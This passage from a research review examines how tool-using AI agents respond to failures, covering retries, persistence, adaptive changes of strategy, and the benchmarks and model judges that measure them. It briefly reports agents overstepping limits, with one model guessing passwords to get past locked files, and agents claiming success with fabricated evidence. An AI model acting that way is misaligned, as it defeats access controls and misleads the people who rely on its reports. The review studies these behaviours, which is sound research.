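The gap between the two versions with a check may be due to chance. Retries added so little because the simulator's timeouts occurred after the request had reached the server, so the action had often already happened. The value of a was therefore small, and retrying could help little. With faults that stop requests from running at all, an agent that never retried would do much worse.

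### Faults that do not clear

The right value of p also depends on where an agent works. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, studied servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. They used a language model to classify 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 public projects, and derived a mix of faults in which 91.3 percent were permanent, 8.0 percent were intermittent and less than 1 percent were transient. A retry would hardly ever work with this mix, but Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that their source overstates lasting faults. People rarely file a bug report about a timeout that clears by itself.

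They then ran two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, in three agent frameworks on 25 tasks. Of the 1,350 runs, 450 included faults drawn from this mix. Those runs had an average task-completion score of 3.23 out of 10, compared with 8.08 for the same setup without injected faults. Across 1,302 faulty calls, the agent next called a different tool in 57 percent of cases, called the same tool again in 21 percent, and gave a fallback answer without any more calls in 22 percent.

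These shares are only a rough guide to how agents treat failure. The 21 percent includes calls with changed arguments, so exact repeats were probably rarer. About a fifth of the faults silently corrupted a result, and an agent that didn't notice would have moved on to its next planned tool, which counts as a switch. Agents also switched after 68 percent of faulty calls in the framework that makes a new list of tools each round, compared with 33 percent in each of the other two.

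Iannillo and colleagues also read reasoning from GPT-OSS 120B in the framework that recorded it. The reasoning typically suggested that a parameter or format was wrong, and the model then tried a small variation or a similar tool. None of the examples established whether the fault was permanent or transient. In 38 runs, an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and the longest chain had 12 retries. Even if a retry of a transient fault worked only one time in five, 12 failures should reduce an initial 0.6 probability that the fault is transient to about 0.09.

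Agents can also continue when the evidence of a lasting fault is much clearer. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added faults to 102 software repair tasks and ran eight models with a limit of 80 steps. Six of the faults were lasting and could only be fixed with outside help, such as source files that the agent had no permission to change. For each fault, the researchers defined what evidence was enough for an agent to stop. For the locked files, an agent had enough evidence once its edit was refused and it had either seen who owned the file or been refused when it tried to change the file's permissions.

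The agents obtained enough evidence in 98.6 percent of the runs with lasting faults, after seven or eight steps on average, yet 33.5 percent of these runs continued to the 80-step limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the limit in 90.4 percent of its runs and Kimi K2.5 in 87.1 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra never did. Some agents also used methods they should not have. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, tried to guess passwords in 16.4 percent of its runs.

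Much of this persistence consisted of varied calls rather than exact repeats. After losing access to their isolated computer, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 each made more than 70 further calls on average. Kimi repeated a call it had already made since the evidence became sufficient in 79.3 percent of cases. Haiku did so in only 5.9 percent, and kept varying its requests although none of them could work.

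Chen, Zhao and colleagues then gave agents a tool for handing the task to a person and told them to use it for lasting faults. Among pairs of runs with enough evidence in both, the share that reached the step limit fell from 34.0 to 6.7 percent. But the tool also led a few agents to stop too soon. In one condition, the isolated computer rejected two calls and then worked normally. In 10 of 816 runs with the new tool, the agent handed over the task during this brief fault. All ten runs failed, with no code changed. The first two error messages were the same as those for a lasting loss of access, so the agent could tell the two faults apart only by trying a third time.

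Handing over a task helps most when somebody can then fix the problem. In a separate test with Qwen3-Coder-30B, the experimenters repaired the environment after each request for help. Reminding the model of the evidence it had collected raised the share of blocked tasks it eventually solved from 7.6 to 21.8 percent.

They also tested automatic retries with the same model. After certain connection or file errors, the harness retried up to twice, waiting one second before the first retry and two seconds before the second. It retried only safe queries. If an edit failed, it ran a harmless command to check whether the computer was available, then let the agent decide what to do next. The experiment covered six conditions and 1,120 runs.

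The automatic retries made no significant difference to the number of tasks solved in any condition. After a brief loss of access, the agents regained the computer in all 102 runs with automatic retries and in all 102 without them. Agents with the retries solved 46 tasks, and agents without them solved 49. When access was lost permanently after an edit, both attempts failed in all 101 runs where the harness made them. Because the model recovered from the brief fault without help, this experiment could not show whether automatic retries would help a model that gives up too early.

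### Matching the response to the cause

Li's simulated services illustrate how much the best response varies between faults:

| What the agent sees | Cause | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| "Service unavailable" and advice to try later | Transient fault | Retry |
| "Too many requests" and a waiting time | Limit on the number of requests | Wait, then retry |
| "Service unavailable" every time | Lasting outage | Stop and report it |
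| An error about a renamed field | Changed interface | Correct the request |
| A timeout on a request that changes something | Request lost, finished or still running | Retry with the same key, or check first if there is no key |

A transient fault and a lasting outage can look the same at first, so an agent may need to retry to find out which it faces. Retrying too little is as much an error as retrying too much. An agent that hands over a task after a brief connection failure loses work that another attempt could have saved, while one that keeps trying to edit a locked file wastes its remaining steps. The right number of retries depends on the cause of the failure, so no fixed number suits both cases.

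## What makes a retry adaptive

An adaptive retry is a new attempt at the same subgoal that follows from a changed belief about why the last attempt failed. It can include an exact repeat of an earlier action. Two of the agent's four possible moves in the opening case do this and still make sense: rerunning the tests after installing the missing yaml library, and repeating an install whose download had timed out. They differ from blind repetition in what the agent believes caused the failure.

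### Actions and beliefs

After a failure, an agent can change its action, its belief about the failure, both or neither. The four moves fit into this grid:

| | Keeps the belief that the failure contradicted | Acts on a changed belief |
|---|---|---|
| Same command | Runs the tests again with nothing changed (blind repeat) | Reruns the tests after installing the library; repeats the install after waiting for the network |
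| Different command | Runs the tests with other flags (varied retry) | Installs the missing library |

When the agent first ran the tests, it assumed that Python could find every library the project needed. The error contradicted that assumption. Rerunning the tests before installing the library, even with extra flags, makes sense only if the assumption still holds. When the agent installs the library, it gives up the assumption. The next test run uses exactly the same command, but the agent has now removed the cause it suspected.

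The repeated install is similar. If the agent concludes that a transient fault stopped the download, waiting a minute and repeating the command follows from that conclusion. The wait is part of the evidence that the agent drew a conclusion, because repeating the install immediately and without explanation would give no sign of one.

A command's place in the grid also depends on what the agent already knows. If the first message had been only "tests failed", asking for more detailed output would have been a good way to look for the cause.

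Keeping a belief after a failure is a mistake only if the failure was evidence against it. An agent that knows a test fails at random can rerun it without changing its mind, because it expected occasional failures. A changed belief can also be wrong. Suppose the agent decides that its version of Python is too old, installs a newer one and sees the same error. It has retried adaptively by the definition used here, although it has not solved the problem. Some researchers reserve "adaptation" for changes that succeed, but that definition combines willingness to drop an explanation with skill at finding the right one.

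### Varied retries

A program that counts identical commands catches blind repeats but misses varied retries. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent had to start a server in the background. Agents usually did this with nohup, a command that keeps a program running after the terminal closes, but the researchers had secretly blocked it. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini received the message "Operation not permitted" and tried more launch commands, which all still used nohup and failed. In another run, the same model read the launch log, identified nohup as the obstacle and started the server without it.

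The failed launches could all differ in their text, yet each relied on the assumption that nohup worked. Comparing only the first word of each command might group them together, but it would also flag ordinary file reading. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) instead defines a loop by meaning, as two consecutive blocks of steps, equal in length, that repeat the same action or intent without advancing the task. A language model can compare the blocks.

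Two attempts with the same intent can rest on different beliefs. An agent that fails to download a package from one server may try another because it now believes the first is down. If the second download also fails, a judge that compares intents could mistake the two attempts for a loop.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports varied retries among 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence against the agents' mistaken belief before the run failed. The agents never mentioned that evidence in 41 of those runs, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on unchanged. Sometimes the system detected that it was stuck. Magentic-One, for example, has a coordinating agent that keeps a progress ledger and can flag loops. But the new plan typically gave the agents a different next step without correcting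 the mistaken belief behind the loop, and they got stuck again in another way.

Agents responded to a problem in 34 of these runs, and no response fully removed the error. This is largely because Wang, Wen and colleagues studied only failed runs and recorded the earliest fault in each whose effects reached the final failure. Any error the agents had fully repaired was therefore excluded. The study gives good examples of varied retries but is poor evidence of how often a new plan works. Claude, Anthropic's model, did all the annotation, and the researchers had no figures on whether people would agree with it.

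### Evidence of a changed belief

The simplest way to find out what an agent believes is to read the reasoning it writes between actions. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) did this for agents working on scientific tasks, such as identifying the ions in a chemical sample. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step by its role, for example forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing a prediction or updating a belief. In 71 percent of the records the agent never updated a belief, and in 26 percent it revised one because evidence had refuted it.

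These numbers suggest that agents seldom revise their ideas in writing, but in some records the agent may have had no reason to, for example because its first hypothesis was right. Agents ignored evidence most often in tasks with a well-defined procedure (82 percent of records) and less often in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60 percent). An agent may also change its mind without writing that it has.

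Stated reasoning can also mislead when an agent states the right belief and then acts against it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in a simple grid world where GPT-OSS 20B correctly wrote that a direction was blocked and then moved that way. Three chosen examples cannot show how common this is. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews broader evidence that written reasoning leaves out real influences on an answer. In one study it cites, reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned using it less than 20 percent of the time.

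Even measuring the mismatch between an agent's words and actions is difficult. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared reading an agent's decision from the last phrase that looked like one with reading it from an explicit tag in which the agent stated its choice. The measured mismatch rates differed by about a factor of ten, so some apparent contradictions are probably errors in reading the text.

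An agent's next action is evidence of whether its retry is adaptive, and this evidence doesn't depend on the agent's own account. An action tests a suspected cause if its result should depend on whether that cause is present. For example, if the agent suspects that the yaml library is missing, listing the installed packages tests that cause, and installing the library removes it. Rerunning the tests with more detailed output does neither, because the first error message had already answered that question.

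An agent can choose a useful action without a clear explanation of the failure. In one of Singh and colleagues' tasks, a script would not start because its first line contained a stray invisible character. GPT-5.4-mini suspected a wrong program path or a problem with line endings, and ran the script in a way that skipped the first line. This worked, but the agent never found out which suspicion was right. Another agent might install a package after every failed test out of habit, so a single action is weak evidence of a particular belief. A series of actions that narrows down the cause is much stronger evidence.

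Researchers can learn more by changing the cause of a failure and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes too. If the agent acts the same way whatever the cause, its action cannot depend on a belief about the cause. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) applied this idea to data-analysis questions by withdrawing or reversing the evidence behind the correct answer. After a reversal, the agent followed the new evidence in 61 percent of runs and kept the original answer in 30 percent. When the evidence was withdrawn, agents often reported that the data supported no answer but then gave the original one, so someone who read only their reasoning would have concluded that their belief had changed.

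*From Evidence to Action* (2026) found something similar in agents that use tools to take consequential actions. Some acted even when researchers withheld the decisive evidence, and agents reacted more to a conflicting claim from the requester than to missing evidence. The paper notes that such experiments show which evidence was available to support an action, not what the model relied on internally.

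Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) also control the agent's history in *MIRAGE-Bench*. They freeze a run just before a likely mistake and ask a model for the next action. Some of the frozen histories contain repeated actions that the agent should recognise and replace. Every model therefore faces the same failures instead of creating its own, as it would in a normal run. Because the method tests only one decision, it cannot show whether the agent later returns to the old approach.

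### A score for the step after a failure

Some evaluations use a second language model to judge whether an agent adapts. *Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "adaptivity" score of this kind as part of a framework called TRACE. Whenever a tool call fails at step t, the judge gives step t + 1 a score of 1 if the agent's reasoning acknowledges the failure and its action is a sensible alternative, and 0 otherwise. The agent's adaptivity score is the average over all failures.

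The researchers produced failures by adding four fake tools with names similar to those of real ones, such as "FastOCR" beside the text-reading tool "OCR". An agent that chose a fake tool was told that the tool was unavailable and advised to consider others. The researchers tested nine models, all now old. The scores, averaged over four judges, included 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.81 for GPT-4.1 and 0.63 for o3-mini.

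When an error message gives both the cause of a failure and the type of remedy, the agent has much less to work out than adaptation normally requires. An agent that follows the advice has shown that it can use explicit guidance. An error such as "Operation not permitted" suggests no remedy, so the agent has to work out which part of its plan to abandon.

The judge's instructions also depart from the written definition. The judge receives the agent's reasoning but not its action, and is told to count changed parameters as adaptive. A retry with changed parameters and a confident explanation can therefore score 1. The paper describes repeated use of the failed tool as non-adaptive, so an agent that sensibly retries after a timeout may score 0. *When Tools Fail* (2026) uses a definition closer to the grid. It counts a retry as a valid recovery if the fault was transient. It also accepts taking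 another route to the goal, or stopping when the task has become unsolvable.

Kim and colleagues tested their judges on labelled examples, and four of the five agreed with the labels at least 96 percent of the time. But the instructions for writing these examples specified a failed call followed by a successful recovery. If most of the examples were recoveries, a judge that nearly always answered "adaptive" would also match most of the labels. The judges agreed less with one another about real agents. Their scores for Claude Sonnet 4 ranged from 0.77 to 0.95, and the exact values are all multiples of 1/22, which suggests that the model encountered only 22 failures.

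Judging one step at a time may also make a judge too generous. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of phone agents, a judge that looked at each screenshot separately agreed less with people than a judge that saw the whole trajectory did, mainly because it was more lenient. The screenshot judge was deciding whether tasks had succeeded, but a judge of adaptation that sees a single thought has even less evidence.

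### Breaking one assumption at a time

Singh and colleagues built a larger test around controlled changes. Their method, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), takes a task that an agent can already solve and breaks one assumption behind the solution. The paper calls this change a "novelty". The instruction and the goal stay the same, and the agent isn't told about the change.

GPT-5.5 first attempts each original task eight times, and the task is kept only if at least one attempt succeeds. A model then reads these attempts and lists the assumptions behind them, such as that a folder is writable or that a tool behaves as usual. It also proposes changes to what the agent can see, which tools it has, what it is allowed to do, or how the system responds. For each selected proposal, a model builds the changed environment and writes a new reference solution.

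The researchers then check the changed task. The new reference solution must succeed and the original one must fail. GPT-5.5 must solve the task in at least one of eight new attempts, and every successful attempt must show a genuine response to the change. The researchers reject the task if any attempt tries to cheat. Without these checks, an agent might fail because the task is impossible, or ignore the change because it is irrelevant, and neither result would show whether the agent can adapt.

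Paired runs from the test fit different cells of the grid:

| Task | Hidden change | Unsuccessful run | Successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack two log files into an archive | A setting adds a folder name to each file | Repeated the same archive command | Switched off the setting and rebuilt the archive |
| Repair pip, Python's package installer | A setting stops pip from searching for packages | Blamed the Python version without checking | Found and removed the setting, then installed a package |
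| Count error messages in logs | The files use another text encoding | Repeated searches and accepted counts of zero | Inspected the files and decoded them first |

The failed archive run is a blind repeat. In the failed pip run, the agent formed a new belief but never tested it. In each of these two tasks, the same model produced both the successful run and the failed one. In the log task, GPT-5.5 failed and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini succeeded. Singh and colleagues chose these runs as illustrations, so the runs show the range of behaviour but not how often each kind occurs.

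The evaluation used pairs of original and changed tasks: 140 from Endless Terminals, a collection of generated tasks; 118 from the TB-Lite benchmark; and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. The researchers made thousands of other pairs for training experiments. Seven models attempted each task five times in the same harness, with at most 32 turns per attempt. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, with original tasks before the slash and changed tasks after it.

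| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 / 74.5 | 93.2 / 71.7 | 88.8 / 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 / 61.9 | 65.0 / 39.5 | 75.9 / 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 / 74.7 | 83.6 / 58.3 | 73.8 / 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 / 74.2 | 70.2 / 49.3 | 66.0 / 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 / 29.4 | 52.7 / 17.6 | 28.0 / 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 / 35.5 | 48.3 / 16.6 | 40.0 / 16.6 |
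| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 / 23.6 | 32.4 / 10.3 | 21.1 / 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 / 53.4 | 63.6 / 37.6 | 56.2 / 39.8 |

Every model did worse after the change, on every set. General ability doesn't fully explain the drop. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original Endless Terminals tasks but scored more than 12 points below both on the changed ones. A drop in points can look small when a model had few successes to lose. Mistral-Large-3 lost only about 14 points on Terminal-Bench 2, but that was two thirds of its successes.

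Singh and colleagues kept only changes that broke the original reference solution, and they chose the final tasks to cover a range of difficulty. The tests are therefore not a random sample of ordinary software changes, and the size of the drop does not estimate how often such changes make an agent fail. The tests are still relevant to practice, since a judge rated 72 percent of the changes as clearly realistic or better.

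### From noticing a change to acting on it

To find where the agents failed, a judge based on GPT-5.5 read the runs on changed Endless Terminals tasks step by step. It looked for six stages:

- **Interacted:** a command touches the affected tool, path or file.
- **Observed:** the output contains evidence of the change.
- **Recognized:** the agent treats that evidence as unexpected.
- **Diagnosed:** the agent identifies the changed condition well enough to respond to it.
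- **Revised:** a changed method removes or avoids the obstacle.
- **Solved:** the agent completes the original task by legitimate means.

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized the change about equally often, in 80.6 and 80.0 percent of runs. GPT-5.5 reached a diagnosis in 78.5 percent of runs and a revised strategy in 77.5 percent, compared with only 55.3 and 47.1 percent for Grok-4.20. Most of Grok-4.20's failures after recognition were therefore failures to reach a diagnosis.

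GPT-5.5 ran with high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 ran without reasoning, so comparing them does not isolate a difference between the models. More reasoning often helps a model adapt. For example, GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5 percent of the changed tasks at low effort and 61.9 percent at high effort. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash did almost as well as GPT-5.5 on these tasks without reasoning, and Kimi-2.6 did slightly worse at high effort than at medium.

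Singh and colleagues also ran a version in which the instruction described the change without suggesting a remedy. With P as the success rate in each version, the share of the lost performance that came back is

(P_disclosed − P_changed) / (P_original − P_changed).

On Endless Terminals, this share averaged 71.7 percent across the models and ranged from 59.2 to 82.1 percent. Most of the failures were therefore avoidable once the model had information about what had changed. The rest of the gap includes cases where the model had this information and still could not work around the change.

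However, an agent that knows about the change from the start can also plan around it and may never adopt the strategy that fails, so it has nothing to abandon. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) comes closer to testing whether agents can abandon a failing strategy, because it gave them a hint about the faulty tools only after they had failed. In a comparison condition, agents got ten more rounds but no hint. Agents did well with the hint, and the paper concludes from this that diagnosis is the main difficulty and that agents can often recover once they know the cause.

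### Retries in the AGNI runs

The judge also labelled the purpose of each step. It counted a step as a "retry" if the agent repeated a failed strategy or tried a superficial variant that kept the failed assumption. The label therefore covers blind repeats and varied retries, but not adaptive ones. All figures in the table are percentages for the changed Endless Terminals tasks.

| Model | Runs with at least one retry | Retries followed by another retry | Diagnoses followed at once by a retry | Runs that stop right after a failed or partial step |
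|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2 | 50 | 11 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17.4 | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 18.1 | 6 | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8 | 40 | 10 | 21 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 28.1 | 35 | 17 | 31 |
| Grok-4.20 | 40.7 | 45 | 14 | 16 |

How often a model starts retrying is separate from how long it continues. Kimi-2.6 retried in slightly more runs than GPT-5.4-mini but nearly always moved on after one retry. If the chance p of another retry were constant, a chain would average 1/(1 − p) retries, or 2 for GPT-5.4-mini and 1.06 for Kimi-2.6. The chance of a chain reaching at least three retries would be p², or 25 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.4 percent for Kimi-2.6. The real chance probably varies between tasks, so a few very long chains could account for much of GPT-5.4-mini's figure.

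Retrying cannot explain most of the failures. Mistral-Large-3 failed 76.4 percent of its attempts at these tasks and retried in only 28.1 percent, so at least 48 percent of its attempts failed without a retry. The same subtraction gives at least 43 percent for GPT-OSS-120B and 24 percent for Grok-4.20. An agent can fail to adapt even if it never repeats itself. Some of these runs ended too early, and in others the agent may have accepted a wrong result, as in the log task.

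Every model succeeded more often when it diagnosed the problem before changing its strategy. GPT-5.5 solved 96 percent of the tasks when it made a diagnosis first, and 68 percent when it changed strategy without one. For Grok-4.20, the figures were 64 and 20 percent. Understanding the cause may well have helped, but problems that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to work around.

### What the judge can and cannot tell

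Fixed scripts decided whether each task had succeeded, so the main drop in performance does not depend on a model's judgment, although the stages and retry counts do. GPT-5.5 solved the original tasks, proposed and built the changes, judged the runs, and was one of the seven models tested. It had solved every changed task at least once, which gives it an advantage, but the changes also targeted assumptions from its earlier runs.

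The judge received the description of the hidden change and the result of the final tests. Its instructions were to base the labels on visible evidence, and to follow the actions where they disagreed with the reasoning. The second instruction is meant to keep the judge from crediting an agent that announces a new plan but repeats the old one. But because the judge received the test results, it may still rate the steps of a passing run as showing more understanding, which would make the link between diagnosis and success look stronger.

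Singh and colleagues do not compare the labels with human ones, and consistency alone would not show that the labels are correct. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports a model judge that agreed with itself 98.2 percent of the time but with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2 percent. It also cites studies in which judges favoured their own output. Large differences between models in the retry table are therefore more trustworthy than small ones, especially in comparisons that include GPT-5.5 itself.

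Knowing the hidden cause helps the judge separate a superficial variation from one that matters. Without it, a judge might not see that five different launch commands share a single fault. But a judge that knows the cause also measures the agent against an answer the agent didn't have. If an agent drops its first explanation, tests a plausible second one and finds it wrong, its belief has changed, but it has not reached the "diagnosed" or "revised" stage. AGNI's stages are based on whether an agent found and overcame the true cause, so they understate how often agents changed their minds.

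## How often coding and terminal agents repeat failed actions

The AGNI retry rates come from tasks that Singh and colleagues altered. Other researchers have counted repetition in ordinary coding and terminal tasks since 2024. Their figures range from about 1 percent of actions to 39 percent of failed runs, partly because they counted different things and tested very different models.

### Failed edits in 2024

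Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model recovers after a failed edit in *SWE-agent*. SWE-agent is a harness in which the model changes a file by naming a range of lines and writing their replacement. A syntax checker tests each edit. If the edit would break the code, the harness discards it, shows the model the error and prompts it to try again. Yang and colleagues count these edits as failed.

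GPT-4 Turbo made at least one failed edit in 51.7 percent of its runs on the full SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks that includes SWE-bench Verified. The runs with failed edits had a median of three and a maximum of 33.

An attempted edit had a 90.5 percent chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2 percent. These figures imply that about 22 percent of first tries failed, because the share that failed, f, satisfies (1 − f) + 0.572f = 0.905.

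Easy edits mostly succeed the first time, so the edits that have already failed once are harder on average. The drop after one failure therefore doesn't show that failing made the model worse at editing. Yang and colleagues also define recovery narrowly, counting it only if a successful edit comes directly after the failed ones. If the agent rereads the file first, the sequence counts as an unsuccessful recovery, even if the next edit works. Rereading may be exactly what an agent should do when it has the wrong line numbers, so in some of the 42.8 percent that "never recovers", the agent may have been adapting.

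Across all runs, the agent recovered in 810 cases, after an average of 2.2 failed edits, and did not recover in 555 cases, after an average of 5.6. These counts do not show whether the agent repeated the same edit or tried different ones.

To estimate how often such sequences ruined a run, the researchers had GPT-4o sort 248 unsuccessful runs on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, into nine categories. It put 23.4 percent in the category for agents that kept making failed edits without recovering. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers checked GPT-4o against only 15 runs they had labelled by hand, and it agreed with them on 87 percent of those.

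### METR's comparison of GPT-4 and o1

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the same version of GPT-4 with a later model in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, examined 31 randomly chosen failures by GPT-4 and 32 failures by o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. The tasks came mainly from software engineering and machine-learning research. The researchers gave each failed run one label:

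| Type of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Incorrect mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Repeated failed actions accounted for 39 percent of GPT-4's failures and 6 percent of o1's. The samples are small, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Kwa and colleagues interpret it as a sign that newer models adapt better to their mistakes. They may well be right, but the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

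The comparison is limited because the two models' failures came from different tasks. As Kwa and colleagues point out, o1 solved more of the easier tasks, so its failures were on harder ones. GPT-4 might also have failed for other reasons on those tasks. The models also differ in much more than their ability to adapt, including their training data and use of reasoning, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of each difference.

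Each run also has only one label, so a run labeled as premature abandonment can't be counted as repetition too. Premature abandonment doubled from 8 runs to 16, and an agent that gives up early has less time to repeat itself. Some of the fall in repetition could therefore be due to agents stopping too soon instead of continuing too long. A better test would give both models the same tasks in the same harness and count repeated actions in every run, including the successful ones.

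The table covers only failed runs, so it leaves out cases where an agent repeats a broken command four times, finds the cause and then solves the task. Repetition was the main problem in 39 percent of GPT-4's failures, but that figure doesn't measure how often GPT-4 changed its approach after an error.

### Long repetitive sequences in SWE-smith

In *SWE-smith* (2025), Yang and colleagues trained a small open model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, to imitate 5,016 successful runs, nearly all by the stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, the small model repeated the same base command at least ten times in a row in more than 25 percent of its runs, compared with less than 4 percent of Claude's.

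Runs with a repetitive sequence of length ten failed 89 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for the small model's runs overall. In many of these runs, the model kept issuing similar commands until it hit the 75-step limit or the spending limit, without proposing a solution. These limits ended 53 percent of the small model's failed runs, often before it had changed any source code. When it submitted a solution by itself, it was right 60 percent of the time, close to Claude's 63 percent. Much of the gap between the two models therefore came from runs that the small model did not finish.

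The harness settings may have caused some of the repetition. For the small model, the harness kept only the five most recent tool outputs in the input. An agent reading a long file under this limit loses the first part before it reaches the end, so it has a reason to reopen the file. The researchers also set the model's temperature to zero, which makes its choices much less random. They used a different configuration to generate Claude's training runs, so differences between the models may not fully explain the gap in repetition.

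The count is weak evidence of repeated failed actions because it includes ordinary reading, and it does not cover adaptive retries. When Yang and colleagues changed the harness to interrupt repetition, the model did not solve more tasks, so it may have repeated actions partly because it could not solve the tasks.

### Repeated fixes in 120 trajectories

In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) came closer to measuring whether agents use feedback. They took 40 runs from each of three older repair agents (RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands), including about ten successes per agent, and labelled by hand how each step related to the next.

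Two consecutive actions count as a repetition if the agent takes the same action with the same parameters, such as running a test twice without changing the code. Parameters count as the same if they match in meaning, even if the text differs. The researchers also recorded whether a result influenced the next action. The table gives percentages for successful runs before the slash and failed runs after it.

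| Agent | Repeated the previous action | Result had little or no effect on the next action |
|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 5.3 / 11.3 | 0.9 / 6.5 |
| AutoCodeRover | 0.0 / 7.3 | 21.7 / 27.2 |
| OpenHands | 0.5 / 1.3 | 2.7 / 5.3 |

All three agents repeated themselves more in failed runs, but the figures for successful runs are based on little data. AutoCodeRover took only about six steps per run, so its rate of zero comes from a few dozen pairs of actions. OpenHands' 0.5 percent probably amounts to one or two pairs. The agents also used different models and tools, and RepairAgent worked on a different benchmark from the other two, so the comparison doesn't establish that its model, GPT-3.5, caused its higher rate.

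The study also looked for common sequences of four actions. Failed RepairAgent runs often contained several consecutive attempts to write a fix. The fixes could differ, so a search for exact repeats could miss these attempts. RepairAgent tests each fix automatically, so it received feedback between attempts. In its reasoning, it often wrote that the last fix had failed and that it needed another, but not why the last one had failed. Such attempts look like varied retries, although the agent may have had a new idea that it did not write down.

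OpenHands and AutoCodeRover sometimes wrote several fixes without testing any of them. This is poor practice, but it isn't perseveration, because no test had shown the earlier fixes were wrong.

Bouzenia and Pradel compared only consecutive steps, so they did not count cases where an agent returned to a failed command five steps later. Their second measure does address adaptation. RepairAgent disregarded results about seven times as often in its failed runs as in its successful ones, though even in the failed runs most results influenced what it did next.

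### What terminal agents do after a decisive error

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined when a run goes wrong and what the agent does afterwards in a much larger study, *Failure as a Process*. They collected runs by seven models in three harnesses on 240 Terminal-Bench tasks, and kept the 89 tasks on which they could compare all 21 combinations of model and harness. This left 1,794 runs, of which 1,184 failed. The seven models all date from 2025 and include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked each failed run and decided the final labels.

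The annotators marked three points in each failed run. The decisive error came at a median of step 7. The run became unrecoverable at around step 12, and the first visible sign of the error appeared at around step 16. "Unrecoverable" here means that the agent never got back on track, though another agent might have.

Zhao and colleagues then identified the behaviour that took up most of the remaining steps:

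| Main behaviour after the run became unrecoverable | Share of failed runs | Share of remaining steps | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

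Repeating the same approach was the main behaviour in only 15 percent of failed runs, but those runs accounted for 29 percent of the remaining steps because they went on for so long. This category includes any agent that mostly continued an unsuccessful strategy, even if it kept changing the details. Each run has only one main behaviour, so more than 15 percent of the runs may have contained some repetition. For example, an agent that repeated a command ten times and then ran checks for twenty steps would probably count under checks.

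Agents that repaired the wrong problem had detected a failure but misdiagnosed it. They tried one plausible repair after another without reconsidering the diagnosis. If the results contradicted that diagnosis, these were also varied retries, and the share of failures dominated by some form of perseveration could be as high as 39 percent. But some agents may never have received evidence against their diagnosis, and their failures would then be misdiagnoses rather than perseveration.

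In one published example, Gemini 2.5 Pro misread an error and kept acting on the misreading over several attempts. It had to create a shared folder and used sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights. The error "sudo: not found" meant that sudo was not installed, but the agent treated it as a lack of permission. Its next command created the folder without sudo and then used sudo to create a user group, which produced the same error. The agent had joined the two parts with "&&", which runs the second part only if the first succeeds, so the error was evidence that the folder had been created. The agent still moved the work to another location and kept using sudo, even in a command that it introduced as an attempt to work without sudo.

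In this study, only 4.1 percent of decisive errors consisted of continuing despite evidence against an assumption, while 30.7 percent came from acting on an assumption the agent had never checked. Repetition more often followed an earlier error, as in the sudo example, than was the original cause of failure.

Zhao and colleagues also studied recovery, which counts of repeated actions don't measure. In 71 percent of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. These agents could therefore often change course, and the presence of errors alone did not distinguish failed runs from successful ones.

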